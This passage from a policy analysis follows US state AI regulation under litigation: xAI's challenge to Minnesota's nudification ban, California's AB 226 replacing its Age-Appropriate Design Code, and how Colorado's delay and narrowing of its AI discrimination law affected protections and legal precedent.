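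In August the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). But on September 4 the judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the bill was signed to sue and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). Minnesota did not have to change its law to win this ruling, which xAI has appealed.

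The federal government does not appear to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. The argument it made in Colorado would be difficult to repeat, because those laws have no provisions on race or sex. The government could file a brief supporting a developer, ask a judge to let it join a case, or bring its own suit on other grounds, such as interference with interstate commerce.

### California's stricter replacement

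A state can also respond to litigation by replacing the challenged law with a stricter one. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked the requirement in California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act for reports on risks to children. In 2026 California passed AB 226, which repealed the act and replaced it with reportedly stricter requirements.

A stricter replacement is less likely to end a lawsuit. Under *Jacksonville*, NetChoice could argue that any duty carried over from the old code harms its members in the same way. But the state can draft the new text knowing the court's objections. California could demand more of companies and still have a stronger case if it replaced the requirement that they give opinions about content with rules on how a service works. The 2024 ruling would still apply to any such requirement it kept.

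The repeal may also keep courts from ever deciding whether the rest of the old code could survive without the blocked reports, since there is little point in answering that question for a repealed statute.

### Delay, weaker duties and no precedent

Colorado passed the country's first broad law on AI discrimination in May 2024. Coloradans will have waited more than two and a half years for any of its protections, and the version that takes effect in 2027 does not require anyone to check a system for bias before using it. Existing civil rights laws still apply, but a rejected tenant who sees only one decision can rarely tell that the software treats a whole group differently. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked the attorney general in October for stronger rules, but rules can't restore duties that the legislature repealed.

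Other states also lost a possible ruling on whether requiring reasonable care from AI developers regulates a product or compels speech, and on whether a duty to prevent unequal outcomes violates equal protection. xAI can make the same arguments against another state's law, and other companies may conclude from Colorado's example that suing is worthwhile even without a ruling.

On the other hand, if Colorado had lost on the claim that building a model is expressive, developers could have cited the decision against testing and safety requirements everywhere. SB 24-205 would have been a poor law for testing that claim, because its disputed definition of discrimination and its diversity exemption made it look like a law about viewpoints. A state defending a duty to secure model weights would have a much easier case.

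Once the court had paused enforcement, Colorado could instead have kept the duty of care in the statute and defended it without exposing any company to penalties while the case continued. It could also have passed the new consumer rights in a separate act not covered by the pause, so that residents did not have to wait for the litigation to end. That would have required legislators who wanted to keep the duty, and by 2026 the governor and attorney general both had doubts about it.
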